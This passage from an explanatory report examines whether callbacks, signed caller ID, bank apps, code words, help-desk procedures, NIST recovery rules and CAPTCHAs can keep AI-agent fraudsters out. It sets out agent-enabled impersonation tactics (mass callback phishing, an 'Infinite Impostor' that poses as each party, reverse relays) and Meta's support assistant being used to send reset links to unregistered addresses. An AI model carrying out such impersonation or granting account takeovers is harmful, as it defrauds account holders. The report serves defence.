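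Extra questions also shut out honest people. If each customer has a 60 percent chance of remembering each answer, only about 22 percent will answer all three correctly. A service can accept two out of three, but that also helps the thief.

The other defence is to ask about things that no public source contains. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) proposes a system in which a language model writes questions from a customer's purchase history or personal documents, accepts answers that don't match word for word, and asks more questions when it needs more certainty. This makes the answers harder to research, because an agent can't find last Tuesday's purchase on LinkedIn, and a file stolen in March won't contain anything that happened the following November.

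Shops email receipts, so a thief with access to a customer's mailbox can use them to answer questions about the customer's purchases. Carlini and colleagues showed that a model can search a mailbox cheaply. The service also has to avoid asking about any transaction that an outsider could have caused, such as a small payment into the account. Accepting approximate answers helps impostors who know roughly what the customer buys.

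Questions about recent activity also offer no protection against a caller who asks the customer for the answers. Someone who believes they are speaking to their bank's fraud team expects to discuss recent payments, and may open the banking app to read them out. In Google's 2018 figures, asking for the location of the last sign-in stopped only 10 percent of bulk phishing attempts. The amount of a payment is harder to guess than a city, but a deceived customer can supply either.

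Questions about recent activity also work poorly for account recovery, which is what knowledge questions have mostly been used for. Customers who have lost access can't look up their last transaction in the app, so they have to remember it.

For recovery, a text-message code works better than a knowledge question. In these studies, honest people succeeded with it more often and guessers far less often. People without a reliable phone can use a recovery code that they saved on paper when they opened the account. NIST requires at least 64 random bits in such a code, compared with about 7 for an American surname, and an attacker can't find it by researching the account holder. An attacker can still call the account holder and persuade them to read it out.

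## Does calling back prove who is on the line?

People who doubt a caller can hang up and phone the organisation the caller claimed to represent. Businesses take the same precaution with written requests. If a supplier emails to say that its bank account has changed, a clerk phones the supplier before paying. This check, called callback verification, proves only that somebody reachable at a number on file confirms the request. That person could still be an impostor or be mistaken.

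Companies use callbacks mainly against business email compromise, in which a thief poses by email as a supplier or an executive to redirect a payment. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) surveyed 465 corporate finance staff in January 2026, and 74 percent said their organisations had faced this fraud in 2025. Ninety-four percent said their organisations required staff to confirm transfer requests by phoning an authorised contact on a number from official records. Respondents rated these callbacks the best of eight precautions, with 63 percent calling them very effective and 31 percent effective.

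These figures count companies that have the rule, so they don't measure how often staff follow it. The people who rated the rule also work with it, and may view their own controls favorably. AFP printed some respondents' accounts of fraud alongside the figures, and two show how the rule fails.

### How callbacks fail

In one account, someone posing as a client emailed new bank details, and the accounts staff phoned the number in the email to confirm them. The company avoided a loss only because its system failed to save the new details and a later wire transfer bounced. Calling a number given in the request doesn't verify who sent it, because a thief would have chosen that number. AI agents make this mistake more dangerous because they can answer the phone and talk like a client's finance department at any hour, for any number of invented clients, which used to require a person.

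Calling the right number doesn't help if a thief controls the line. Phone companies move numbers to new SIM cards and forward calls on request, and a thief who persuades one to do so will receive the callback. Because this persuasion happens in conversation, agents could make it cheaper. But each takeover captures only one number, and the owner may notice that calls have stopped. The thief may find it easier to get the number on file changed a few weeks before asking for money. Most companies appear to know about this risk, since 96 percent of AFP's respondents had policies for verifying changes to contact details, invoices and bank deposits.

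Often nobody calls back. In the other account, a thief took over a real supplier's mailbox and sent false invoices, which passed every normal approval step. The thief also asked for a change of bank account, and staff entered it before the treasury department could confirm it. Emails like these were already easy to send, and AI agents can add a follow-up phone call from a "supplier" who complains that the payment is late. Even the best-warned participants in the ViKing experiment often gave in, so a warning alone won't make every clerk insist on a callback. A company can remove the clerk's discretion by programming its payment system to hold a changed account until a second employee records the callback.

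Sometimes the callback reaches the right person, but the thief has deceived them into confirming the request. A bank that phones a customer about an unusual transfer may hear that everything is fine, because the thief has convinced the customer that the money is going to a safe account. Agents probably worsen this failure more than the others, because keeping someone deceived for days takes many conversations and an agent can hold them all.

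Zafar and colleagues describe an extreme version called the Infinite Impostor, an agent that secretly sits between two people and poses as each to the other. In their example, it stands between a landlord and a prospective tenant and collects the deposit. The tenant can't easily call back, because the only contact details they have came from the agent. Zafar and colleagues extend the idea to suppliers and their clients, but this is less convincing because a client who has the supplier's number on file could expose the agent with one call. The supplier's staff would know nothing about a new bank account.

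### When the victim places the call

ATHR, the voice-phishing tool on sale in 2026, is built for callback phishing, in which a message about an invented problem leads the victim to phone the thief. People who would hang up on a stranger may trust a call they placed themselves. Technology that checks incoming calls doesn't help, because the call is outgoing.

This fraud used to need a staffed phone line. Suppose a mass email persuades 100 people to call for ten minutes each, half of them in the first two hours. Those 50 calls would keep more than four people busy for the full two hours, and some victims would still have to queue. The other 50, spread over the next day, would occupy one person for about eight hours. The gang had to pay people to wait for calls or lose the victims who gave up. Software can answer as many calls at once as it has lines, and costs little between calls. At ViKing's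 price, all 1,000 minutes would cost about $212.

### Dialling a number recorded earlier

In a strong callback, the checker ends the first call and dials a number recorded before the request arrived, from a source the requester couldn't influence. Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* gives bank customers the same advice: hang up and ring the number on their payment card or the bank's website. A callback is weak if the requester can choose who answers, as happens when the checker rings a number in the message, returns a missed call or lets the caller transfer the line to "the fraud team".

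Zafar and colleagues argue that cost protected callbacks, which is fair for the weak forms, since they fail once an attacker can afford to have someone answer the phone. The strong form is also protected because the attacker's agent isn't on the call, so its fluency makes no difference to the clerk. The attacker has to seize the line, alter the record or deceive the person who answers, and has to do it again for every supplier. Cheap conversation helps with each of these but isn't enough to accomplish any of them.

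The strong form depends on somebody deciding to use it. A company can make callbacks compulsory, but a bank customer has to break off a conversation with a convincing and apparently helpful person. Phone companies, banks and researchers have therefore looked for ways to prove where an incoming call comes from, so that the recipient doesn't have to hang up and check.

### What a signed caller ID proves

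Callers can falsify the number that appears on the recipient's phone, a practice called spoofing. US rules require phone companies to follow a set of technical standards called STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks. The company that puts a call onto such a network attaches a signed token containing its own name, the calling number and a grade called an attestation. The recipient's phone company checks the signature with the signer's public key.

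The three grades describe how much the signing company knows about its customer. The definitions below come from *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals by the FCC, the US telecoms regulator. The figures come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) and cover calls received by phone companies that use TransNexus' call-signing and robocall-prevention software.

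| Grade | What the signing company asserts | Share of all calls | Robocalls among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the link to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, as with many calls from abroad, or can't meet the tests for A or B | 8.0% | 7.8% |

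A grade A call is much less likely to be a robocall than a grade C call. But there are so many more grade A calls that the two grades contain similar numbers of robocalls. Out of every 1,000 calls, about 5 are grade A robocalls and about 6 are grade C robocalls.

None of the grades shows who the caller is or whether the caller is honest. The FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) acknowledges that the system can help people spot a spoofed number but doesn't tell them who is calling. A swindler who rents a number under a company name can properly receive an A. According to *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023), the system authenticates the phone company, and everyone else has to trust what that company says about the caller.

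Some phone companies also award grades they shouldn't. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed calls that played a deepfake of President Biden's voice. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had received an A or a B. The FCC cites both cases and notes that STI-GA, the body that runs the system, had permanently expelled companies on its own initiative only for failing to pay fees or supply revenue data. More than 1,900 US providers take part, according to STI-GA's *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026), so a swindler refused by one company can try others.

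Many calls arrive with no signature, so a recipient can infer very little from a missing one. TransNexus found signatures on 54.8 percent of calls in August 2026, the highest share it had recorded. Calls with grade A had risen from 30.1 percent of the total in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*. Older parts of the telephone network can't carry the token, so a call that passes through one of them loses it. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) discusses a remedy where phone companies send the token separately over the internet and match it to the call at the other end.

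In May 2026 the FCC proposed to write the grades into its rules, specify what a company must do to award an A, and make the governing body investigate suspicious signers. In November it adopted a separate rule requiring internet phone companies to provide new certifications before getting direct access to US numbers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. Both measures would make it harder to spoof numbers or obtain them in bulk. They would do less to stop a gang that needs only 30 lines and can register a plausible business.

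### Phones that authenticate each other

Researchers have tried to make the two phones check each other without relying on the companies in between. In *AuthLoop*, Reaves, Blue and Traynor (2016) describe a system in which the phones exchange cryptographic messages as sound within the call, much as old modems did. The phone network carries data so slowly this way that TLS 1.2, the protocol browsers then used to authenticate websites, would have taken about 97 seconds. Their shortened protocol took about 9 seconds. The prototype ran between PCs and never connected to a telephone network, according to *Spoofing Against Spoofing*.

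The successor system, *AuthentiCall* (Reaves, Blue and colleagues, 2017), uses the phone's data connection, which is faster. Each user first proves control of a phone number to a central server, which issues a certificate for it. When someone places a call, the server alerts the recipient's phone, and the two phones exchange certificates, signed messages and the values needed to compute a shared key. The recipient's phone rings only after each phone has shown that it computed the same key. The exchange adds between 1 and 1.41 seconds.

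The phones also have to confirm that nobody has replaced the audio after the check. They can't compare the sound exactly because phone networks compress it, so each phone computes a short digest of every second of speech, designed to change little under compression. Ordinary network processing changed 10 to 20 percent of the digest's bits, while substituting different speech changed 48 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Reaves and colleagues report that the system detected 99 percent of tampered audio and that a typical user would see a false alarm about once in six years.

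*CallShield* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) returned to the voice channel, for calls where neither phone can rely on the internet. The software hides one bit in every 40 milliseconds of speech as a faint change to the sound. The caller's phone has to answer a challenge using a secret key that it shares with the recipient's phone. Authentication succeeded in 99.2 percent of tests on clean audio and more than 95 percent on distorted audio, and no attacker without the key got through. But at 25 bits a second, the exchange takes 63 seconds on average, more than half the length of an average ViKing scam call. The caller and recipient also have to set up the key beforehand, which a bank could do when a customer opens an account.

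*How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) describes a similar idea for ordinary phones, which Google began releasing in June 2026, starting with its own Pixel phones. When a contact calls, their phone silently sends a confirmation over an encrypted messaging channel. If none arrives, the recipient's phone checks with the contact's phone and displays a warning if that phone isn't making a call. The feature is on by default, but both people must use Google's phone app. It protects against a scammer who clones a relative's voice and spoofs their number, but not against one who uses the cloned voice from an unfamiliar number and claims to have lost their phone.

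### Bank apps that show who is calling

A bank knows whether its staff are on the phone to a customer, and it can tell the customer securely through its app. Monzo, a British app-based bank, began doing this in 2023. If the app shows that nobody from the bank is on the line, Monzo tells customers to hang up and report the call. Starling Bank shows a similar message on its home and payment screens, where a customer under pressure to transfer money would be looking. Customers have reported more than 18,000 attempted frauds through Monzo's feature, according to *New Nationwide call checker tool*, an article by the British consumer organisation Which?. That total shows that people use the feature, but not how many were deceived without checking it.

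Later versions require less initiative from the customer. Revolut (2026) launched a feature in January that detects when someone opens its app during a call, including a call made through another app, and shows whether they are talking to the bank. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes a feature that checks with a participating bank's app when a call appears to come from that bank, and hangs up if the bank isn't calling. Android also blocks calls that appear to come from numbers the bank uses only to receive calls. Google planned to start with Revolut, Itaú and Nubank, and add more banks later in 2026.

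The automatic version works only on calls that appear to come from the bank. If a thief calls from another number, the call gets through, and the customer has to open the app and believe what it shows. An agent has time to explain the message away, for instance by claiming to work for a separate fraud department. These apps still protect better than a signed caller ID, because the answer comes from the bank, which knows for certain whether it is calling.

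Barclays instead has the customer ask the caller to trigger a notification in the Barclays app. This check would fail if a thief could trigger the same notification by phoning the real bank and posing as the customer, because the customer would then take the thief for the bank. This reverse relay would require the thief to hold two conversations at once, which is awkward for a person but easy for an AI agent. Starling's and Monzo's displays avoid the problem by showing whether the bank is talking to the customer.

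### Agreed code words

Two people can also agree on a word in advance and ask for it when a call seems suspicious. Forty-two percent of AFP's respondents used passcodes known only to the two parties to a wire transfer and never sent by email. Fifty-two percent rated them very effective, compared with 63 percent for callbacks. Starling has encouraged customers to use "Safe Phrases" of this kind, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank introduces tool to combat bank impersonation scams*.

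An attacker can't find a good code word through research, because nobody has published it, and cloning a relative's voice doesn't reveal it. But the attacker can ask for it. If a caller with a daughter's voice tells her father that she needs to check he is really her father, he may say the word. An agent could then use it on another relative a minute later. To prevent this, the person receiving the call has to ask for the word and never give it, but people in a panic forget such rules. Having a different word for each side would help. CallShield avoids the problem because the phones transmit only a value computed from the secret and a fresh challenge, which is useless in the next call.

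### Software that listens for scams

A phone could check what the caller says instead of where the call comes from. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on transcripts of Chinese phone calls. The models received one speaker's turn at a time and were asked after each turn whether the call was fraudulent or safe. On real recordings, they caught at least 98 percent of scams, and at least 94 percent of their warnings were right. Those recordings came from public video sites, so the scams in them may be more blatant than typical ones.

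The researchers also used invented calls, and put suspicious words such as "payment" in the innocent ones. The table shows the results on those calls, first when the models had to choose between fraud and safe, and then when they could also answer "uncertain" and wait.

| Model | Scams caught | Warnings that were right | Scams caught, with "uncertain" | Warnings that were right, with "uncertain" |
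|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 77% | 98% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 76% | 98% | 77% |
| GLM4 | 100% | 70% | 98% | 83% |
| Doubao | 98% | 94% | 90% | 100% |
| ERNIE | 100% | 70% | 94% | 85% |

The scores suggest that about half of the invented calls were scams and that GPT-4 raised a false alarm on about 30 percent of the innocent ones. Scams are much rarer in daily life. If one call in 100 about payments or identity is fraudulent, GPT-4 would flag that call and about 30 innocent ones, so only one warning in 31 would be right. Shen and colleagues expect people who receive many false alarms to ignore the warnings or turn them off. Doubao with the "uncertain" option raised no false alarms on these calls but missed a tenth of the scams.

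Another drawback of waiting for more evidence is that warnings arrive later. In one test, a model that had to decide immediately flagged an airline's agent for mentioning a payment while rebooking a flight. When it could answer "uncertain", it classified the call correctly, but only when the conversation ended. A warning that late can't help someone who has already read out a passcode.

These models are old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But the study used recorded and invented scams that weren't designed to avoid a detector. A gang that runs its own calling software could test different stories against a detector before phoning anyone, which would be slow and expensive for human callers.

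More accurate models would not remove the privacy problem. A detector of this kind has to transcribe the conversation, including calls to doctors and lawyers, and Rabhi and colleagues warn about systems that send whole conversations to a central service. Running the model on the phone would avoid this, but software would still analyse what the person at the other end says, and that person is nearly always innocent.

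## Can a help desk tell an employee or customer from an impostor?

People lose phones, forget passwords and break security keys, so every service needs a way to let them back in without the thing they normally sign in with. Thieves can use it too. A thief who persuades a help desk to replace an employee's passkey never has to defeat the passkey. If a thief has several routes into an account, with chances of success p₁, p₂ and so on, the best of them sets the account's real strength:

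max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

An employer that moves its staff from text-message codes to passkeys lowers a thief's chance of getting in through the normal login. But if its help desk still gives a reset to one impostor in 20, the thief's overall chance of getting in is still at least one in 20.

Callers also pose as the help desk, as in the Odido theft and the Microsoft 365 thefts that Paganini (2026) describes in *IT Help Desk Impersonation Lets Hackers Bypass MFA*. The employee then has to spot the impostor, which is the help desk's job when a caller requests a reset.

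### What the clerk has to go on

A reset request usually starts with someone who gives a name and says they can't sign in. Clorox, the US maker of cleaning products, had a written procedure for this, which The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes from court papers. From January 2023, staff had to send the caller to MyID, a self-service tool that verified people and let them reset their own passwords. If MyID wasn't available, staff had to ask for the account username and the name of the caller's manager. After a reset, they had to email both the employee and the manager.

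The fallback is to ask two questions about work. Everyone on the same team can answer them, and an agent that builds profiles from the public web would often find the manager's name too. Some desks ask for an employee number, which is harder to look up, but thieves can steal the personnel files that contain it, and honest employees may not remember it.

That leaves the caller's manner, which is weak evidence of identity. A locked-out employee with a meeting in ten minutes sounds as urgent as a thief. Company jargon is no more reliable, since the man who phoned Odido used it fluently.

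The clerk also knows that nearly all callers are genuine. Suppose a desk handles 2,000 resets a month, one of them for a thief, and the staff turn away everyone who sounds slightly suspicious. If 5 percent of honest callers sound that way, the desk would refuse about 100 of them for a chance of stopping one impostor. Staff who are expected to be helpful will soon stop turning those callers away.

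### Clorox, August 2023

Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, in July 2025. The sequence below is Clorox's account, taken from its complaint, which quotes recorded calls.

On 11 August 2023 a caller asked a help desk for a new password for an employee's Okta account, which controlled sign-in. The clerk told the caller to connect to the company's private network first. The caller had no password for that either, and the clerk reset both passwords. The caller then reported trouble with Microsoft's second sign-in step, and the clerk reset that too. In two more calls that day, the caller got the Microsoft step and the Okta login reset again. The desk also changed the phone number that received the employee's text-message codes.

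The intruder used that account to study the company's network and pick out an IT security employee. Two more calls produced resets for that person, whose account had wide privileges. According to The Record, Clorox alleges that no clerk verified the caller at any point and that nobody sent the warning emails.

Clorox found the intruder after three hours, but had to take its systems offline, stop manufacturing and process orders by hand. It put the damage at $380 million, including $49 million for repairs, and later recovered $100 million from insurers. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) also reports Cognizant's response that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, and that it performed them reasonably. Cognizant also called Clorox's internal security inept. The criticism is self-serving but has some force, because Clorox's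 systems let a front-line clerk replace a password, a second factor and a phone number without anyone else's approval.

### MGM Resorts and Marks & Spencer

A month later, hackers broke into MGM Resorts, the casino company. David Bradbury, the security chief at Okta, said the attack began when hackers tricked MGM's IT help desk, according to The Star's *MGM Resorts hackers broke in after tricking IT service desk* (2023). Okta had warned its customers about such calls in August. Claims Journal's *Hackers who Breached Casino Giants MGM, Caesars also Hit 3 Other Firms* (2023) reports that two hacking groups, ALPHV and Scattered Spider, had hit five Okta clients since August.

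A widely repeated version adds that the hackers found an MGM employee on LinkedIn and then phoned the help desk. Stay Safe Online's *MGM Data Breach Linked to Vishing* quotes this account from a post by vx-underground, a group that collects malware. Bradbury supports the part about the help desk, but the LinkedIn detail depends on that post.

MGM shut down its systems to contain the damage, and digital room keys and slot machines stopped working. MGM Resorts (2023) told US regulators that the disruption would reduce a measure of its September earnings by about $100 million and add less than $10 million in one-time costs. Occupancy fell to 88 percent, from 93 percent a year earlier. The hackers also took personal details of customers who had dealt with the company before March 2019, including some passport and Social Security numbers.

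The callers in both 2023 cases were human. The attacks came the year before researchers first described ViKing, and nobody involved has suggested that software made the calls.

The third case is less certain. Hackers entered the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer on 17 April 2025. The company noticed two days later and estimated the cost at £300 million in operating profit, according to the Irish Examiner's *M&S says April cyberattack caused by 'sophisticated impersonation' of third-party*. The chairman, Archie Norman, told members of parliament that the hackers had impersonated one of the company's third-party users. King's College London's *How M&S responds to its cyber attack could have a serious impact* adds that a contractor's support desk "seems" to have reset an administrator's password. Norman did not suggest that software did the impersonating.

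These figures are the victims' losses, not the thieves' gains. A thief earns nothing from shutting down a casino unless the owner pays a ransom. The figures show why companies should care about resets, but they are little help in predicting how often thieves will find it worthwhile to request one.

### What software callers would add

Norman also told the committee that M&S had 50,000 people working for it, including contractors, and that "the attacker only has to be lucky once". The Grocer, a trade magazine, reported the remark. The same arithmetic applies to a help desk. Suppose that one clerk in 20 skips the procedure and that each call reaches a clerk at random. The chance of reaching at least one such clerk in n calls is

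1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is about half after 14 calls and 90 percent after 45. If each call takes ten minutes, 45 calls take seven and a half hours and cost $95 at ViKing's price. One person paid $20 an hour could do it in a day for $150, so with a target as large as MGM, as with Odido, the price of the calls hardly matters.

Clerks may recognise the voice of a human caller they turned away that morning. Software can use a different voice and a different employee's name for each call. It can also pass on what it learns to later calls. For example, a clerk who refuses a reset because the caller didn't know the employee number has revealed what to find out before the next call. Human gangs can share notes too, but more slowly and less completely. The obvious defence is to log refused requests across the whole desk. NIST requires services to count wrong passcode guesses, but a help desk has no such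 count unless the company builds one.

All of this is inference. The observed facts are that human callers obtained repeated resets from one desk in one day, and that criminals now sell software that phones account holders. The closest experiment is ViKing's test on volunteer secretaries, whose job differs from a help-desk clerk's but also encourages people to be helpful.

Cheap automated calls should matter most for small firms, but they would cut the cost of a successful attack by a little under half. If an automated attempt uses a $3 profile of an employee and a ten-minute call for $2.12, and one attempt in 50 works, each success costs $256. A human caller paid $20 an hour, spending 18 minutes on research and ten on the call, would cost $467 per success. On price alone, the software would newly expose only firms from which a thief could take between $256 and $467. The supply of callers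 would change more, because a gang with no human callers could try a thousand firms in a week.

At some small firms, the person who resets passwords knows everyone's voice, a protection that large firms lack. A firm loses this protection when it hands the work to an outside IT company, and a cloned voice might defeat it anyway.

### When the help desk is software

In March 2026 Meta announced AI support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts that could reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. On 31 May, instructions for abusing it spread on Telegram, and hackers used it to deface the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the hackers also claimed to have seized short account names worth more than half a million dollars.

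The hackers asked the assistant to use an email address that the account holder had never registered, and the system sent a password reset link to that address. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes this to a bug in separate code that failed to compare the address with the one on file. Meta disabled the tool the day it found the problem and cancelled the outstanding reset links.

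The abuse had started around 17 April, and Meta notified 20,225 people, according to a Maine filing cited in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026). That averages roughly 450 accounts a day, although the resets may have bunched at the end. Whittaker writes "at least", but the total is presumably an upper bound. Meta told Nebraska that its count of 37 users there was an upper bound because some owners may have used the tool legitimately.

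Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that support bots are as eager to help, and as open to trickery, as human staff. He may well be right, but this case is weak evidence for it. If Meta's explanation is correct, the hackers didn't need to persuade the bot, because the check that should have blocked their request didn't run. Willison (2026), in *1st June 2026*, objected to the design, writing, "Don't wire your support bot up to allow one-shot account takeovers!"

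Even a careless human help desk limits attackers in a way that an automated verifier doesn't. Thieves who phone a desk must wait for a free clerk, and a request that fools one clerk may fail with the next. Meta's assistant could serve any number of people at once and made the same mistake each time. But one repair corrected the mistake in every conversation, whereas Clorox's weekly meetings with the contractor's managers evidently didn't reach every clerk.

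The damage was limited to accounts protected only by a password. If the owner had turned on a second factor, a thief who had reset the password still needed that factor to log in, and Krebs on Security judged that even a text-message code would probably have stopped the thief. At Clorox, the help desk reset the second factor along with the password, so it offered no protection.

Meta had a reason to automate account recovery. Getting back into a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with a ticketing system, according to a security blog that Krebs on Security quotes. A recovery process also fails if it is so slow that honest people give up, and the delay creates pressure for a shortcut.

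### Taking the decision away from the person on the call

Clorox's rules were reasonable, but a clerk could carry out a reset without following them. The remedy is to have the system block a reset until it has the required evidence. A clerk or chatbot could start the request and explain the steps, while separate software checked a code or required a second employee's approval. If one clerk in 20 skips the checks, requiring two independent approvals would let through one impostor in 400. The real rate would be higher, because the second approver will tend to trust the first.

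Some people will fail any automatic check, so a company still needs a few senior staff to handle exceptions, and callers will have to wait for them. Suppose that 10,000 employees each need one reset a year and that stricter checks take ten more minutes from both the employee and the clerk. At $20 an hour, the extra time would cost about $67,000 a year. Preventing one loss as large as the one Clorox claims would cover that cost for about 5,700 years. Most companies have much less to lose, but they also have fewer resets to handle.

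### NIST's recovery rules

The 2025 guidelines from Temoshok and colleagues treat recovery as a procedure with its own evidence. For an account protected by two factors, the person must do one of the following:

- produce two recovery codes of different kinds (saved, sent to a registered address or sent to a trusted contact)
- produce one such code and sign in with a factor that still works
- repeat the original identity check, if the service carried one out

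A recovery code sent by text or voice call lasts at most ten minutes, one sent by email 24 hours, and one sent by post within the contiguous United States 21 days. The service must confirm a new recovery address before relying on it. If the account holder originally proved their identity in person at the strictest level and signs in at the top level, the service must also compare their face or fingerprint with the sample it took during that identity check.

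The rules also cover the tricks used in these cases. Changing the phone number that receives codes counts as adding a new sign-in method, which normally requires signing in at the account's existing level of security. The caller to Clorox couldn't have done that. The rules also allow codes to be sent only to a registered address, but Meta's assistant sent reset links to addresses that weren't on the account.

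Checks that require two codes are weaker against a caller who targets the account holder, because the account holder can read out both codes as easily as one. A second code makes the thief's work harder mainly when a different person holds it.

Every recovery must also trigger a notice to the account holder, and a service must support at least two addresses for these notices. A thief may be reading messages sent to the address that received the recovery code, so if that is the only notification address, the service must also send the notice by post. A notice doesn't block the thief, so it helps only if the account holder reads it and responds before the thief does harm.

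Temoshok and colleagues require less proof to lock an account than to open one. A single factor is enough to report a lost device, because leaving a stolen device active usually does more harm than cancelling one by mistake. A help desk can do the same by letting staff freeze an account on weak evidence but requiring strong evidence to reopen it. However, a prankster could then lock people out.

### Someone who vouches

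Clorox's fallback was to ask the caller for their manager's name. Asking the manager to confirm the caller's identity is much stronger, provided the desk calls a number in the company directory and the manager then speaks to the employee. This is a form of callback, so it has the same weaknesses, and it takes two people's time instead of one. Some employees also work while their manager is asleep.

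For customers, the equivalent is a trusted contact, a friend or relative whom the account holder names in advance. NIST allows an extra 24 hours for the contact to pass on the code, and recommends an annual reminder to review the list. The number of contacts matters. Suppose a thief can talk one contact in three into giving up a code, the rate for the best-warned group in the ViKing study, and that the real owner can reach each contact nine times in ten. If the contacts act independently, the results are:

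| Rule | Thief succeeds | Owner gets back in |
|---|---|---|
| One contact, who must agree | 33% | 90% |
| Any one of three | 70% | 99.9% |
| Any two of three | 26% | 97% |
| All three | 4% | 73% |

Letting any one of three contacts vouch is more convenient than relying on a single contact, but it more than doubles the thief's chances, because the thief only has to find the most trusting of the three. Requiring two of three is both more convenient and more secure than relying on one. These comparisons assume that the contacts judge independently. That understates the thief's chances if a convincing clone of the owner's voice could fool the whole family, but overstates them if one suspicious contact warns the others. An AI agent can call all three at once, which leaves less time for a warning.

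### Waiting, or turning up

NIST accepts that recovery may involve "extended waiting times" but sets no minimum. A delay gives the account holder time to see the recovery notice. If half of the account holders who haven't yet seen a warning see it each day, only one in eight will still have missed it after three days. In the Clorox complaint, all of the first employee's resets took place on one day, so a 24-hour wait might have let warning emails arrive first, if anyone had sent them. But an attacker's AI agent could phone the account holder and explain the notice away.

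An employee who can't work for three days costs $480 at $20 an hour, while three days without Instagram is only an annoyance. Employers could shorten the wait for people with better evidence of their identity, such as a working second factor. The guidelines don't include data on how many honest people each recovery method locks out or how much support it requires. The closest figure is from Google's study of account recovery, in which fewer than a fifth of people who tried a text-message code failed.

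Requiring the person to appear at an office makes attackers almost as scarce as they used to be. For each account, even a gang with many phone lines would have to send someone who resembled the employee, and that person would have to get a forged document past a guard and risk arrest. But M&S had contractors who may have been as far away as India, and Instagram has no counter for its users to visit. For these contractors and users, the nearest substitute is a video call.

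## Can a test for a live human keep agents out?

A help desk can use a video call to check who is asking for a reset, but this works only if software can't fake a convincing face and voice in real time. Other checks also assume that software can't pass for a human, including the puzzles that ask website visitors to prove they are not robots, the bank phone lines that recognise a customer's voice, and the apps that ask for a selfie. If these checks worked, attackers would again need a person for each conversation.

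### Puzzles that put a price on entry

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that is easy for people and hard for software, and that a website can generate and mark automatically. Websites place one before actions they don't want programs to repeat, such as opening an account or trying a password. Early versions showed distorted letters.

Cheap labour defeated CAPTCHAs before software did. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) studied companies that sold solutions. A program opening email accounts in bulk would send each puzzle to one of these companies, which showed it to a worker and returned the typed answer. Prices ran from $1 to $20 per thousand solutions, and $2 was common. The researchers bought solutions from eight companies. Answers typically came back in 14 seconds, and all but one of the companies got 86 to 89 percent right.

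Software struggled to compete with human solvers at those prices. Motoyama and colleagues considered a hypothetical program that cost $10,000 to write and solved one kind of CAPTCHA 30 percent of the time. It would have to be used about 65 million times to become cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per thousand CAPTCHAs, and the website could change its puzzle long before then.

CAPTCHAs therefore worked by adding about a fifth of a cent to the cost of each attempt. If one in 1,000 passwords on a thief's leaked list still works and each opened account sells for $1, an attempt earns a tenth of a cent on average, so the CAPTCHA makes the attack unprofitable. The same cost is negligible for a scam caller who makes $100 from one conversation in 260, or about 38 cents per conversation.

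Temoshok and colleagues still suggest such challenges to prevent deliberate lockouts. Their limit of 100 wrong guesses in a row lets a vandal lock people out by guessing wrongly on purpose. Locking 100,000 accounts takes ten million attempts, and solving a CAPTCHA for each would cost $20,000 at the common 2010 price.

### How well models solve the puzzles

In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a test of 20 modern kinds of CAPTCHA, people solved 93.3 percent and every AI model tested did far worse. Nine months later, several of the same researchers reported in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) that the gap had closed on some kinds. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 always passed a test that asked them to pick out an animal, and leading models solved 80 to 90 percent of "Bingo" puzzles, which ask the visitor to complete a row by swapping two pictures. An agent can turn the grid into text,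 search for a swap that works and click twice.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. The table shows the success rates of the three best models.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean web page | 90% | 74% | 70% |
| Page with distracting content | 79% | 66% | 70% |
| Harder versions of five kinds | 62% | 24% | 37% |
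| Solving process also checked, eight kinds | 24% | 45% | 26% |

For the last row, the test site also recorded clicks and drags, and rejected a correct answer if the steps leading to it didn't look valid. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 88 percent on the same eight kinds without that check.

Song and colleagues conclude that agents can't yet reliably stand in for people on protected websites. That unreliability matters to a customer who wants an agent to finish a purchase, but an attacker can try again. An agent that succeeds on 45 percent of tries has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five, if the tries are independent. Motoyama and colleagues noted that many forums blocked an address after five to seven failures, so a limit of that kind would stop few such agents.

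Liu and colleagues designed 27 new kinds of puzzle around things people perceive easily, such as motion, shadows and the number of holes in an object. People solved 98.8 percent of them, in about 31 seconds each. The best agent, using GPT-5.2, solved 5.9 percent. The researchers kept only puzzles that Gemini 3 Flash mostly failed and people mostly passed, which guaranteed part of the gap. The failure of the other models, which weren't used to select the puzzles, is better evidence that the puzzles are hard for agents. By late 2026, stronger models had replaced the ones used in both studies.

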